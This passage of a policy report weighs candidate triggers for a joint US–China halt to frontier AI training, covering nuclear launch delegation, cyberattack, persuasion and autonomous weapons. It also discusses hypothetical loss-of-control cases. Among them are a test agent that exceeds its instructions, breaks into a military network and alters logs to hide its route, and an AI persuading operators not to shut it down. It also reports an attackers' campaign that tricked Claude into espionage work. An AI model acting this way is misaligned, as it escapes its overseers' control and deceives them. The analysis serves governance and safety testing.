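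Each government would also have to trust the other's examiners. Chinese standards already let developers commission outside safety assessments, and they envisage independent researchers auditing open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic advocates. According to CBS News, Trump has said of America's lead that he is "not looking to open it up". The two sides might start with a narrower exchange, in which each writes some of the staged escapes for the other's laboratories and learns only how many were caught. This would reveal little about how the models work.

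An incident would still be useful as a backstop. After one, developers in both countries could be required to repeat the demonstration within a few weeks. Any developer that had not passed by the deadline would stop training, and all of them would stop if the failure proved general. The governments could then act before investigators had determined the cause of the incident, and a company that reported one promptly wouldn't automatically shut down its own industry.

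## Can a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons serve as a training halt trigger?

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two governments have come to publishing the same sentence about a specific AI danger, and both have good reason to fear that danger. Despite its appeal, the agreement is difficult to use as a trigger for a training halt because it concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how companies train it.

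### What the two presidents agreed

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China published two English versions. The main one, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), says the leaders "stressed" the need for human control rather than "affirmed" it, and omits the sentence about military AI. The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account released a few hours later, uses "affirmed" and includes that sentence. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Han and Yang wrote 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "humans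 should remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons".

These differences are minor, and the agreement is much better documented than the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which only American officials have described. None of the versions mentions AI in the clause about nuclear weapons, though the surrounding sentences make clear that AI is the subject. Read literally, the promise would also rule out a tripwire that uses no AI.

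Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he says he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. His long-term worry was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. The statement was mostly new for China. According to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said this, whereas the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop".

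American experts had expected an early agreement, but it took a year. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staffer, predicted that any deal with the Chinese would be "low-hanging fruit", and Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) named nuclear command as a likely candidate. Accounts of the May 2024 talks in Geneva conflict. The Japan Times (2024) reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, report a belief that the talks did not cover launch decisions. Four attendees recalled the Chinese dismissing runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

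A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a conference text in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan declined to explain the change, saying, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He has since said that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. China may have accepted this one because it limited nothing that either country was known to be building.

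### What "the decision" leaves out

The Lima statement covers the leader's decision and arguably no other step in nuclear command and control. Before the leader chooses a response, satellites and radars detect possible launches, analysts judge whether they are real, and planners prepare a list of options. Communications crews then send the leader's order to forces that already have targets.

Suppose an AI system warns a US president that 200 missiles are on their way and reports that its warnings are 99.9 per cent accurate. It lists three responses and recommends one. The president has six minutes to decide and accepts the recommendation. The United States has kept its promise that a human would make the decision, although software produced the warning, the options and most of the pressure on the president.

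The accuracy figure could also badly mislead the president. If the chance of a real attack on a tense day is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without one, false alarms outnumber real ones about ten to one. A given alarm then has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. People under stress tend to trust the machine anyway, which is known as automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) lists this bias among the dangers of AI in nuclear command, along with shorter decision times and menus of options that omit the creative ones. It concludes that the principle of a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or ways to hold one another to account.

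According to Al Bayan, Philip Reiner, who heads a California research institute, told The New York Times that no state has given AI control over launching nuclear weapons, but that AI systems increasingly shape the information behind the decision. France and Britain address this by promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions, while the Lima statement has no equivalent of "informing".

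### Why both governments fear it

A mistaken launch by either country would probably bring retaliation, so both would suffer terribly. In the two-state model, L is about as large as it can be.

Such mistakes have nearly happened. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In both cases people doubted the warnings, whereas an automatic launch system would have had to detect the error itself.

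Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the launch decision for themselves. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls China's arsenal. Neither leader has shown much willingness to share power, and giving a machine launch authority would hand over the greatest power either of them has. However, a leader who fears disobedience might trust software more than officers, because software can't refuse an order out of conscience.

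### The case for automatic retaliation

Cold War planners knew that a state might gain from delegating a nuclear launch to a machine, because doing so could help deter a decapitating strike. Such a strike is meant to kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. If an enemy expects it to work, nuclear deterrence weakens. A system that retaliates without the leaders removes the enemy's reason to kill them.

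The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic nuclear launch system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether the military command was still in contact. If it detected explosions and lost contact with the command, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered leaving out the officers but decided to keep them.

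Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This benefit didn't depend on deterring an enemy, which Perimeter couldn't do because Moscow kept it secret.

In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, went further and proposed in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States develop its own AI-based system. They argued that faster weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond.

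China may now have the stronger motive to automate nuclear launches. It says it would never use nuclear weapons first, so its arsenal is useful only if enough of it survives an attack. It has an estimated 620 warheads, while the United States has about 1,800 deployed and thousands more in storage. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers, many of whom fear that AI will help the United States find and track China's missiles well enough to destroy them in a first strike. According to Al Bayan, the researchers warn that the time to make a decision could shrink from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A leader with 90 seconds might well consider launching on warning of an attack, and could then easily go on to let software act on the warning.

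The benefit of full automation is smaller than it looks, however, because a state can instead have a backup run by a human crew. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a decapitating strike is 20 in 10,000 without any backup, 11 in 10,000 with a bunker crew like Perimeter's, and 10 in 10,000 with a fully automatic system. The crew provides nearly all of the benefit, and replacing it with a machine prevents only one more strike in 10,000 years. If a mistaken launch would be as bad as the strike, the machine is worth having only if it adds less than one mistaken launch in 10,000 years. No government could show that new software was that reliable, since nobody has seen it operate in a nuclear war. Missile submarines also provide much of the same assurance without automating the launch decision.

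A frightened state with a vulnerable arsenal could want to delegate launch decisions to AI, so the claim that delegation has no benefit is too strong. But delegation offers little benefit over the alternatives, and the shared loss is enormous. Considered on its own, full delegation therefore probably passes the mutual-fear test.

### A rule on use and a trigger for a halt

A danger that passes the test must also give the parties information about the models they are training. They would learn very little about those models from a breach of the Lima promise.

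The ban restricts what an AI system is connected to, regardless of what the system can do. An army could use one copy of a model to schedule repairs on missile trucks and connect another copy to its launch communications with permission to send orders. Both copies would get the same score on any test, but only the second would breach the ban. The remedy is to disconnect that copy, which halting every frontier training run in both countries would not do.

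A country could breach the ban without advanced AI. A programmer could write the essential rule in a few lines of code, which would send the launch order if sensors detect nuclear explosions at home and headquarters has been silent for 30 minutes. A computer from the 1980s could run it. If China or the United States installed such a program, a trigger based on the ban would oblige both countries to stop training language models, even though the program itself was never trained.

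A far more capable model could comply with the ban. Suppose an American company trains a system that automates nearly all AI research and runs it in a data centre with no military connections. This is one of the developments that people who worry about losing control of AI fear most. But the system has no role in launching nuclear weapons, so both governments would have kept their promise and the company could go on to train successors.

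Testing during training can't detect a breach of the ban. Suppose evaluators put a new model through 1,000 simulated crises and it recommends a nuclear strike in 30 of them. That is a good reason to keep the model out of nuclear command, but it doesn't show that anyone has put it there. The evidence would be in some of the most secret systems either state has, and an inspector who gained access might still miss it. The designers of Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, meant leaders to activate it only in a crisis, so an inspector visiting on an ordinary day would have found people in charge.

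Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the consequences of military AI in general depend more on the organisations that adopt it than on the capabilities of any one model.

The two governments could still attach a halt to the ban as a penalty, even though stopping training would not fix the breach. But a state that badly wanted to stop its rival's AI programme would then have an incentive to break the ban itself. It could connect a crude program to one of its own missile units, announce the breach and demand the halt.

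### Models that can break into nuclear command

The best fix is to base the trigger on what a model can do rather than how it is used. The parties would halt if testers found a model that could penetrate nuclear command systems or deceive the people who run them. A laboratory could build a mock warning network, remove the model's safeguards and see whether it could insert false radar tracks or a forged order. An old tripwire program would not trigger a halt under this test, but a highly capable model could, even if it had no connection to missiles.

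Once the trigger is rewritten this way, though, a model that passed the mock test would mostly have shown general skill at cyberattack, not anything specific to nuclear weapons. Breaking into a warning network takes much the same skills as breaking into a bank or a power company: finding unknown flaws, stealing credentials, moving from one machine to the next and altering records without anyone noticing. One or both governments might not want to give those skills up. A state that expected a war might want to blind its rival's command system, which is close to what the Chinese researchers fear from the United States. The trigger therefore has the same weakness as one based on offensive cyber capability, which gives a large advantage to a state that develops it unilaterally.

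The mock network would also have to resemble the real one, but neither government would show the other how its warning system works. A pass might therefore mean that the laboratory had built an easy target, and a failure would offer little reassurance because the real network might be easier to attack.

The other possibility is that nobody ordered the attack. Suppose a test agent assigned to collect weather data gets into a military network and alters the logs to hide its route. This is alarming because the agent exceeded its instructions and deceived its supervisors, and it would be nearly as alarming if the agent had entered a hospital's network. The danger here is loss of control, and the staged escapes proposed for that danger would test for it more directly, without a replica of any country's nuclear systems.

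The stakes are higher when nuclear weapons are involved, so negotiators who had already agreed on a cyber or loss-of-control trigger could reasonably set a lower threshold for models that showed any ability to interfere with nuclear warning systems.

### Laws and votes since Lima

In the annual defence act of December 2024, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it set no penalty for violations. A 2023 bill to deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control never became law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human judgement in military AI. Frudd reports that neither had passed by late November.

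In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other countries to make similar declarations. It went further by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

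The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against it, as did Russia, North Korea, France and Britain. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

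The United States therefore voted against a text that cited its own promise approvingly. The vote is weak evidence that it wants to automate launches, because France and Britain also voted against the text, which noted their policy of human control too. All three more likely objected to the United Nations supervising their arsenals. The United States explained its opposition to a companion resolution on military AI by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

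Support for human control over nuclear launches continues to spread. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally renounced it.

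### What the statement is still useful for

Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that people in the industry have since advised the Trump administration to seek more narrow deals like this one with Beijing instead of a single sweeping one. The precedent shows that both bureaucracies can approve a precise sentence about one danger while they are fighting over chips.

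The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is weak evidence that either government would keep a promise that went against its interests, because neither was tempted to break the ban and neither could tell if the other had. Ten years of apparent compliance would hardly change either government's estimate of whether its rival would stop training.

The statement could do more as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting what either side has. The two governments could start by defining human control, for instance as requiring an officer to check a warning against a second source that uses no AI before it reaches the president. The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt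 AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to remain relevant for years, so there may be time for these steps.

No official talks on AI in nuclear weapons have followed the 2024 statement, and Trump, Xi and Putin did not mention the subject when they met in Shenzhen, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. More talks about launch authority would not address China's main worry. Chinese researchers fear an American AI that can find China's missiles, which would be just as dangerous to China if a human president gave the order to fire.

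## Why do cyberattack, persuasion and battlefield autonomy make poor triggers?

An American AI that could find Chinese missiles would be useful to Washington for the same reason that Beijing fears it. The same is mostly true of cyberattack, persuasion and battlefield autonomy. Each government can sincerely object to the other having these capabilities and still want them for itself. A trigger based on any of them would therefore require both governments to give up something they value, although a narrower part of each capability comes closer to passing the mutual-fear test.

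### Cyber operations the two states attribute to each other

Prepositioning means breaking into a network in peacetime and keeping a way back in for use during a war. In their 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, American intelligence agencies accuse China of doing this to critical infrastructure in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a secret meeting at which a Chinese delegation linked intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous and the newspaper's sources unnamed, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. If they were right, China was using the intrusions to pressure Washington over Taiwan, which is a clear benefit to one side alone.

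China makes a similar accusation. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of a long hacking campaign against the National Time Service Center, which supplies standard time to China's telecommunications, finance, transport and defence sectors (Nextgov/FCW, *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems*, 2025). The ministry said the Americans wanted to be able to "disable and sabotage" a ground-based timing system (The Record). It claimed to have evidence but included none in its announcement (Fortune, 2025). The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the claim.

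Outsiders can't fully verify either story. But each government evidently believes the other is preparing to damage its infrastructure in a war, so each will want at least an equal ability to damage the other's.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign in which its AI model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tricked Claude into helping. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

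If human labour were the only constraint, a team that did 10 to 20 per cent of the work itself could run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. An intelligence agency would value that highly. The case also complicates the idea of a unilateral payoff, because the attackers used a model made by a company in the rival country.

### What the 2026 evaluations found

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can see how far an attacker gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two, and in May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both. It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

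The simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A real power company would have staff and software looking for intruders. The results therefore show that AI can carry out a long attack on its own, but not that it would succeed against a well-defended target. The trend may matter more than the scores. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two newest models then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

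OpenAI's formal threshold for dangerous cyber capability is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this threshold, and on 1 September it decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the decision was based partly on the model having found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

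That is a company's judgement of its own product, but some outside evidence supports it. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on a test suite built from real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos can do, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews that dispute. The dispute matters less for the mutual-fear test than it might seem, because a government that overrates a weapon will want it as much as if the rating were accurate.

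If the two countries had adopted OpenAI's threshold as a trigger, they would have had to halt frontier training on 1 September. OpenAI itself treated the danger mainly as a problem of safeguards and access. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, but it restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the designation. It then limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

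### Finding flaws to repair them or to use them

During one evaluation, Astra discovered two unknown software flaws and used them to attack the test system. OpenAI is reporting both to the software's maintainers so they can repair them. An intelligence agency with the same model could have kept the flaws secret and used them. The model would have done the same work in either case, so no test of the model could distinguish a defensive capability from an offensive one.

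A trigger aimed at cyberattacks would therefore also deprive defenders of a useful tool. OpenAI admits that Astra's restrictions will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. Anthropic cites Claude's usefulness to defenders as its reason for continuing to develop it after the espionage campaign, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. The argument is sound, even though both companies profit from making it.

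Suppose only one of the two countries has a model that finds 100 serious flaws in software they both use. That country could fix the flaws in its own power companies' computers within a month and tell nobody else. Until the other country found the same flaws, the first would be safer than before and able to attack it. Even a government with no wish to attack anyone would want to be the one with the model.

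### Criminals, hospitals and power grids

A more promising trigger would cover only attacks by non-state actors. Criminals now run operations that until recently only states or large teams could manage. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy had each sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken a team of skilled operators a year earlier. One extortion group gained access to airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' home electric-vehicle chargers.

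Both governments would lose if criminals had AI tools for cyberattack, but the same tools would also help the governments themselves. Skilled labour is scarce in cyber operations, even for a superpower, so a model that lets one criminal do the work of a team also lets an intelligence agency do far more. By contrast, a model that tutors beginners in known pathogens adds little to a state that already employs thousands of biologists.

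Controls on access would suit both governments better than a halt, as the IDAIS scientists recognised in London. But those controls may not hold for long. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, although it does not know whether open models will match the latest jumps at the frontier.

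Another version would limit the trigger to attacks on certain targets. A state gains almost nothing militarily by shutting down a hospital, and both countries would be horrified if an AI did so. Power grids are different, because armies, ports and arms factories need electricity, and the accusations about Volt Typhoon and the time centre suggest that both states want to be able to interrupt such services. Even for hospitals, a test would have no distinct skill to measure, because hospitals run much of the same software as everyone else. A model that can break into a hospital's network can probably break into an army payroll office's too.

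An actual attack would also be a poor trigger. If an AI agent shut down a hospital without orders, that would be a loss of control, which the triggers proposed for that danger would already cover. If a criminal ordered the attack, a halt would punish two governments for something neither did. Anyone who wanted AI development to stop could also try to halt frontier training in both countries by attacking a single hospital. Anthropic's investigators now find that they can tell little about who is behind an attack from its sophistication, so the parties might not even be able to establish that the attacker was a criminal.

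### Whether mutual vulnerability outweighs the advantage

Advocates of a cyber trigger can reply that the ability to attack infrastructure isn't worth much to either side. Both economies depend on networks, and each state could retaliate against a cyberattack in kind or with missiles. The damage could also spread back to the attacker. In 2017, malware that Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. If the two states see themselves as equally exposed, they might conclude that both would be better off without the capability.

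This argument is a good reason to expect restraint in peacetime, but it is less convincing in a war over Taiwan, when either state might accept heavy losses at home to delay the other's forces by a week. A state can also benefit from a threat it never carries out, as with nuclear weapons, and the Chinese delegation's reported remarks would make little sense otherwise.

Even if deterrence removed all the value of attacking, a country would still benefit from repairing its own networks. Suppose one country's programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing an infrastructure catastrophe, with a loss of 100 for each side, so the expected loss to each is 10. If the country continues alone, it gains 4 from being able to threaten the rival's grid and 12 from finding flaws in its own networks first. Mutual vulnerability might reduce the 4 to nothing, but the 12 would still exceed the expected loss.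 The 12 might even grow, because a country that feels vulnerable has more reason to want a model that can find its weaknesses.

Mutual vulnerability to cyberattack is a better argument for promising not to attack certain targets than for halting training. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American and Chinese government experts recommended that states not damage one another's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The recommendation was voluntary, and the accusations since then suggest it has had limited effect. Still, a promise to leave hospitals and power grids alone would address this danger more directly than a training halt, and both countries could keep their defensive tools.

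Cyberattack would come closer to being a danger both states fear if having the best model made a state no safer from it. That could happen if AI found new flaws faster than even a well-prepared country could repair them. A government could test for this by giving its own utilities the best available model for six months, then measuring whether attackers using the same model succeed less often. Evidence that both states had withdrawn from each other's power and water networks would also count, because it would suggest that they no longer valued being able to threaten them. Each state could check its own networks for intruders, though never with complete confidence.

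### How persuasive AI is

The fullest evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

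| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | How many points more AI achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had good reason to try hard, since all but the random members of the public could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they improved only slightly, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

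AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at spotting false ones.

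In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to have long conversations, which a foreign government couldn't easily arrange for millions of voters. If it reached 5 per cent of an electorate and 2 in 100 of those people changed their vote, that would be one vote in a thousand, enough to matter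 only in a very close election. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that.

### Foreign influence and public mobilisation

American officials mainly worry that a foreign government will use AI to influence Americans. The *AI Action Plan* lists this danger, and a 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business reflected a similar fear about the app's recommendations. But the concern isn't consistent. According to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, an analysis by a British think tank, the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment does not mention the use of AI in disinformation or election interference.

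Chinese regulators worry about influence from anyone, including Chinese companies and citizens. Since 2022 they have required providers of recommendation algorithms with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" to register them, and they later extended a similar rule to generative AI. They fear that a service could organise people or spread views outside the Party's control. Using a chatbot to bring people to a campaign rally would be ordinary politics in the United States, but in China it could be the kind of use the rules were meant to catch.

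Neither government objects to persuasion as such. China's Communist Party openly regards guiding public opinion as part of its job, and a more persuasive AI would help it do so. American prosecutors have accused Chinese police officers of running fake accounts aimed at people abroad. The US military secretly used fake accounts during the Covid-19 pandemic to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines, as Reuters revealed in 2024. A government with the more persuasive model could do such work with fewer people and in more languages.

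Persuasion also makes a poor common trigger because the two countries aren't equally exposed to it. China blocks most foreign chatbots and social media and can order Chinese companies to remove posts. American law gives the government much less control over what people read, so a persuasive Chinese AI could reach Americans more easily than an American one could reach people in China. Beijing might therefore expect to gain more by continuing alone, while Washington might think it had more to lose from the other side's tool.

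A halt to frontier training might do little to limit AI persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study led by Hackenburg, which found that factual richness affected persuasiveness more than model size or personalisation did. In experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, presenting relevant facts and evidence was also effective. If a developer can make an existing model more persuasive by instructing it to use more facts, a state could keep improving its propaganda during a halt.

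One persuasion danger passes the mutual-fear test. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI with its own objectives could persuade the people meant to check it. No government wants a model that talks testers into approving it or ministers into giving it more access. This danger fits better under loss of control, and testers could add it to the staged escapes by having the model try to talk an operator out of shutting it down. AI-assisted fraud is another shared problem, since criminals in either country can rob people in both, but the losses are far too small to justify a halt.

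Persuasion in general would become a shared fear if governments found they couldn't direct it. For instance, a long-term study might show that people who talk to the same AI every day gradually adopt views that neither its developer nor their government intended. The effects would have to persist and grow with repetition, unlike those measured so far. Both governments would then have reason to fear their own companies' models as well as their rival's.

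### American and Chinese plans for autonomous weapons

Armies want autonomous weapons because they are cheap and numerous and can work when the enemy jams their radio links. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. People still control many of these drones remotely, so the figure shows the value of drones more than of autonomy, but it helps explain why both the United States and China are spending heavily.

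On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon intends to open the command by October 2027 but still needs approval from Congress (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). In the meantime, a programme called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop weapons faster. They will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

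The announcement came five days after the Washington summit and seven weeks before Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military AI decisions. The announcement and the agreement need not conflict, since the Pentagon could build thousands of autonomous drones and still have an officer launch them.

China has similar ambitions. Its 2019 defence white paper said war was becoming more "intelligent", and the 2022 Party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. At a parade in September 2025 the army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. China also makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could probably produce military ones in very large numbers. Outsiders can learn little from a parade about how well the software works, or from either country's public documents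 about what its forces could do in a war.

American planners expect China to have more ships and missiles close to Taiwan and want large numbers of cheap drones to offset them. Chinese planners have to assume those drones would attack a Chinese invasion fleet. Autonomous drones would give either army a large advantage if its enemy had none, because it could keep fighting after both sides had jammed each other's communications. Neither side has an obvious substitute for them.

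### What the two states accept in public

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review some weapons before development but bans no category. The United States has long resisted a treaty on these weapons.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition is very narrow. The weapon must be lethal, indiscriminate and free of human intervention throughout its operation. It must also be impossible to stop once started, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that selects and attacks tanks by itself would fall outside the definition if its operators could call it back. China has since divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable kinds, which leaves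 it plenty of room to build the acceptable ones.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views. The United States voted for it and China abstained. Both had endorsed a non-binding call to action in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China refused. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

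These texts involved much smaller commitments than a halt would. If neither power would sign a non-binding declaration on military AI, the two are unlikely to agree to a binding trigger based on battlefield autonomy.

The weapon that China's definition describes probably passes the mutual-fear test, because no commander wants a weapon that he can't recall and that may attack his own side. Both countries could therefore easily accept a ban on it, but the ban would limit little of what either army plans to build.

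Accidental escalation is a more serious shared danger. Suppose American and Chinese drone boats meet near Taiwan. One side's software misclassifies a turn as an attack and fires, the other side's boats return fire, and twenty vessels are sinking before either commander sees a report. Both states would lose from a war that started this way. They could reduce the risk without stopping a training run, by keeping autonomous vessels a fixed distance apart and requiring a person to authorise the first shot.

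Many of these weapons also depend little on frontier training. A drone that recognises tanks needs a small model that runs on a cheap chip, so a halt to frontier training would not affect it. Software that plans a whole campaign might depend much more on frontier models. Hegseth lists "superintelligence", along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, among the things that have made low-cost precision weapons possible. If he believes that, he would probably see a halt as disarmament.

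Battlefield autonomy would become a plausible trigger if newer frontier models made accidental escalation more likely and safer rules of engagement couldn't prevent it. The two countries could test this in a joint simulation where each supplied a commercial model to control a fictional fleet, so neither had to reveal its military software. They would run the same crisis hundreds of times with successive generations of models and count how often fighting began without an order from either commander. If the count rose with each generation and stayed high even when a person had to approve the first shot, both armed forces would have evidence that better models made their own weapons less safe.

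## Does the same trigger cost the leading and the trailing power equally?

The United States and China could fear a danger equally and still lose very different things by stopping. American companies build the best models, so the United States is the leading power and China the trailing one. If a halt stopped both countries where they are, China would lose its chance to catch up, while the United States would lose its lead under a halt that let China draw level.

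The two-state model set the value of a joint halt at 0 for both countries, which ignores the lead that one of them would give up. Suppose each government expects to lose 19 if neither stops, as in the first invented case. If a halt would mean giving up a lead that the United States values at 25, Washington would rather keep racing. Beijing has no lead to lose, so it would rather stop, even though both governments fear the danger equally.

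### How far behind China is

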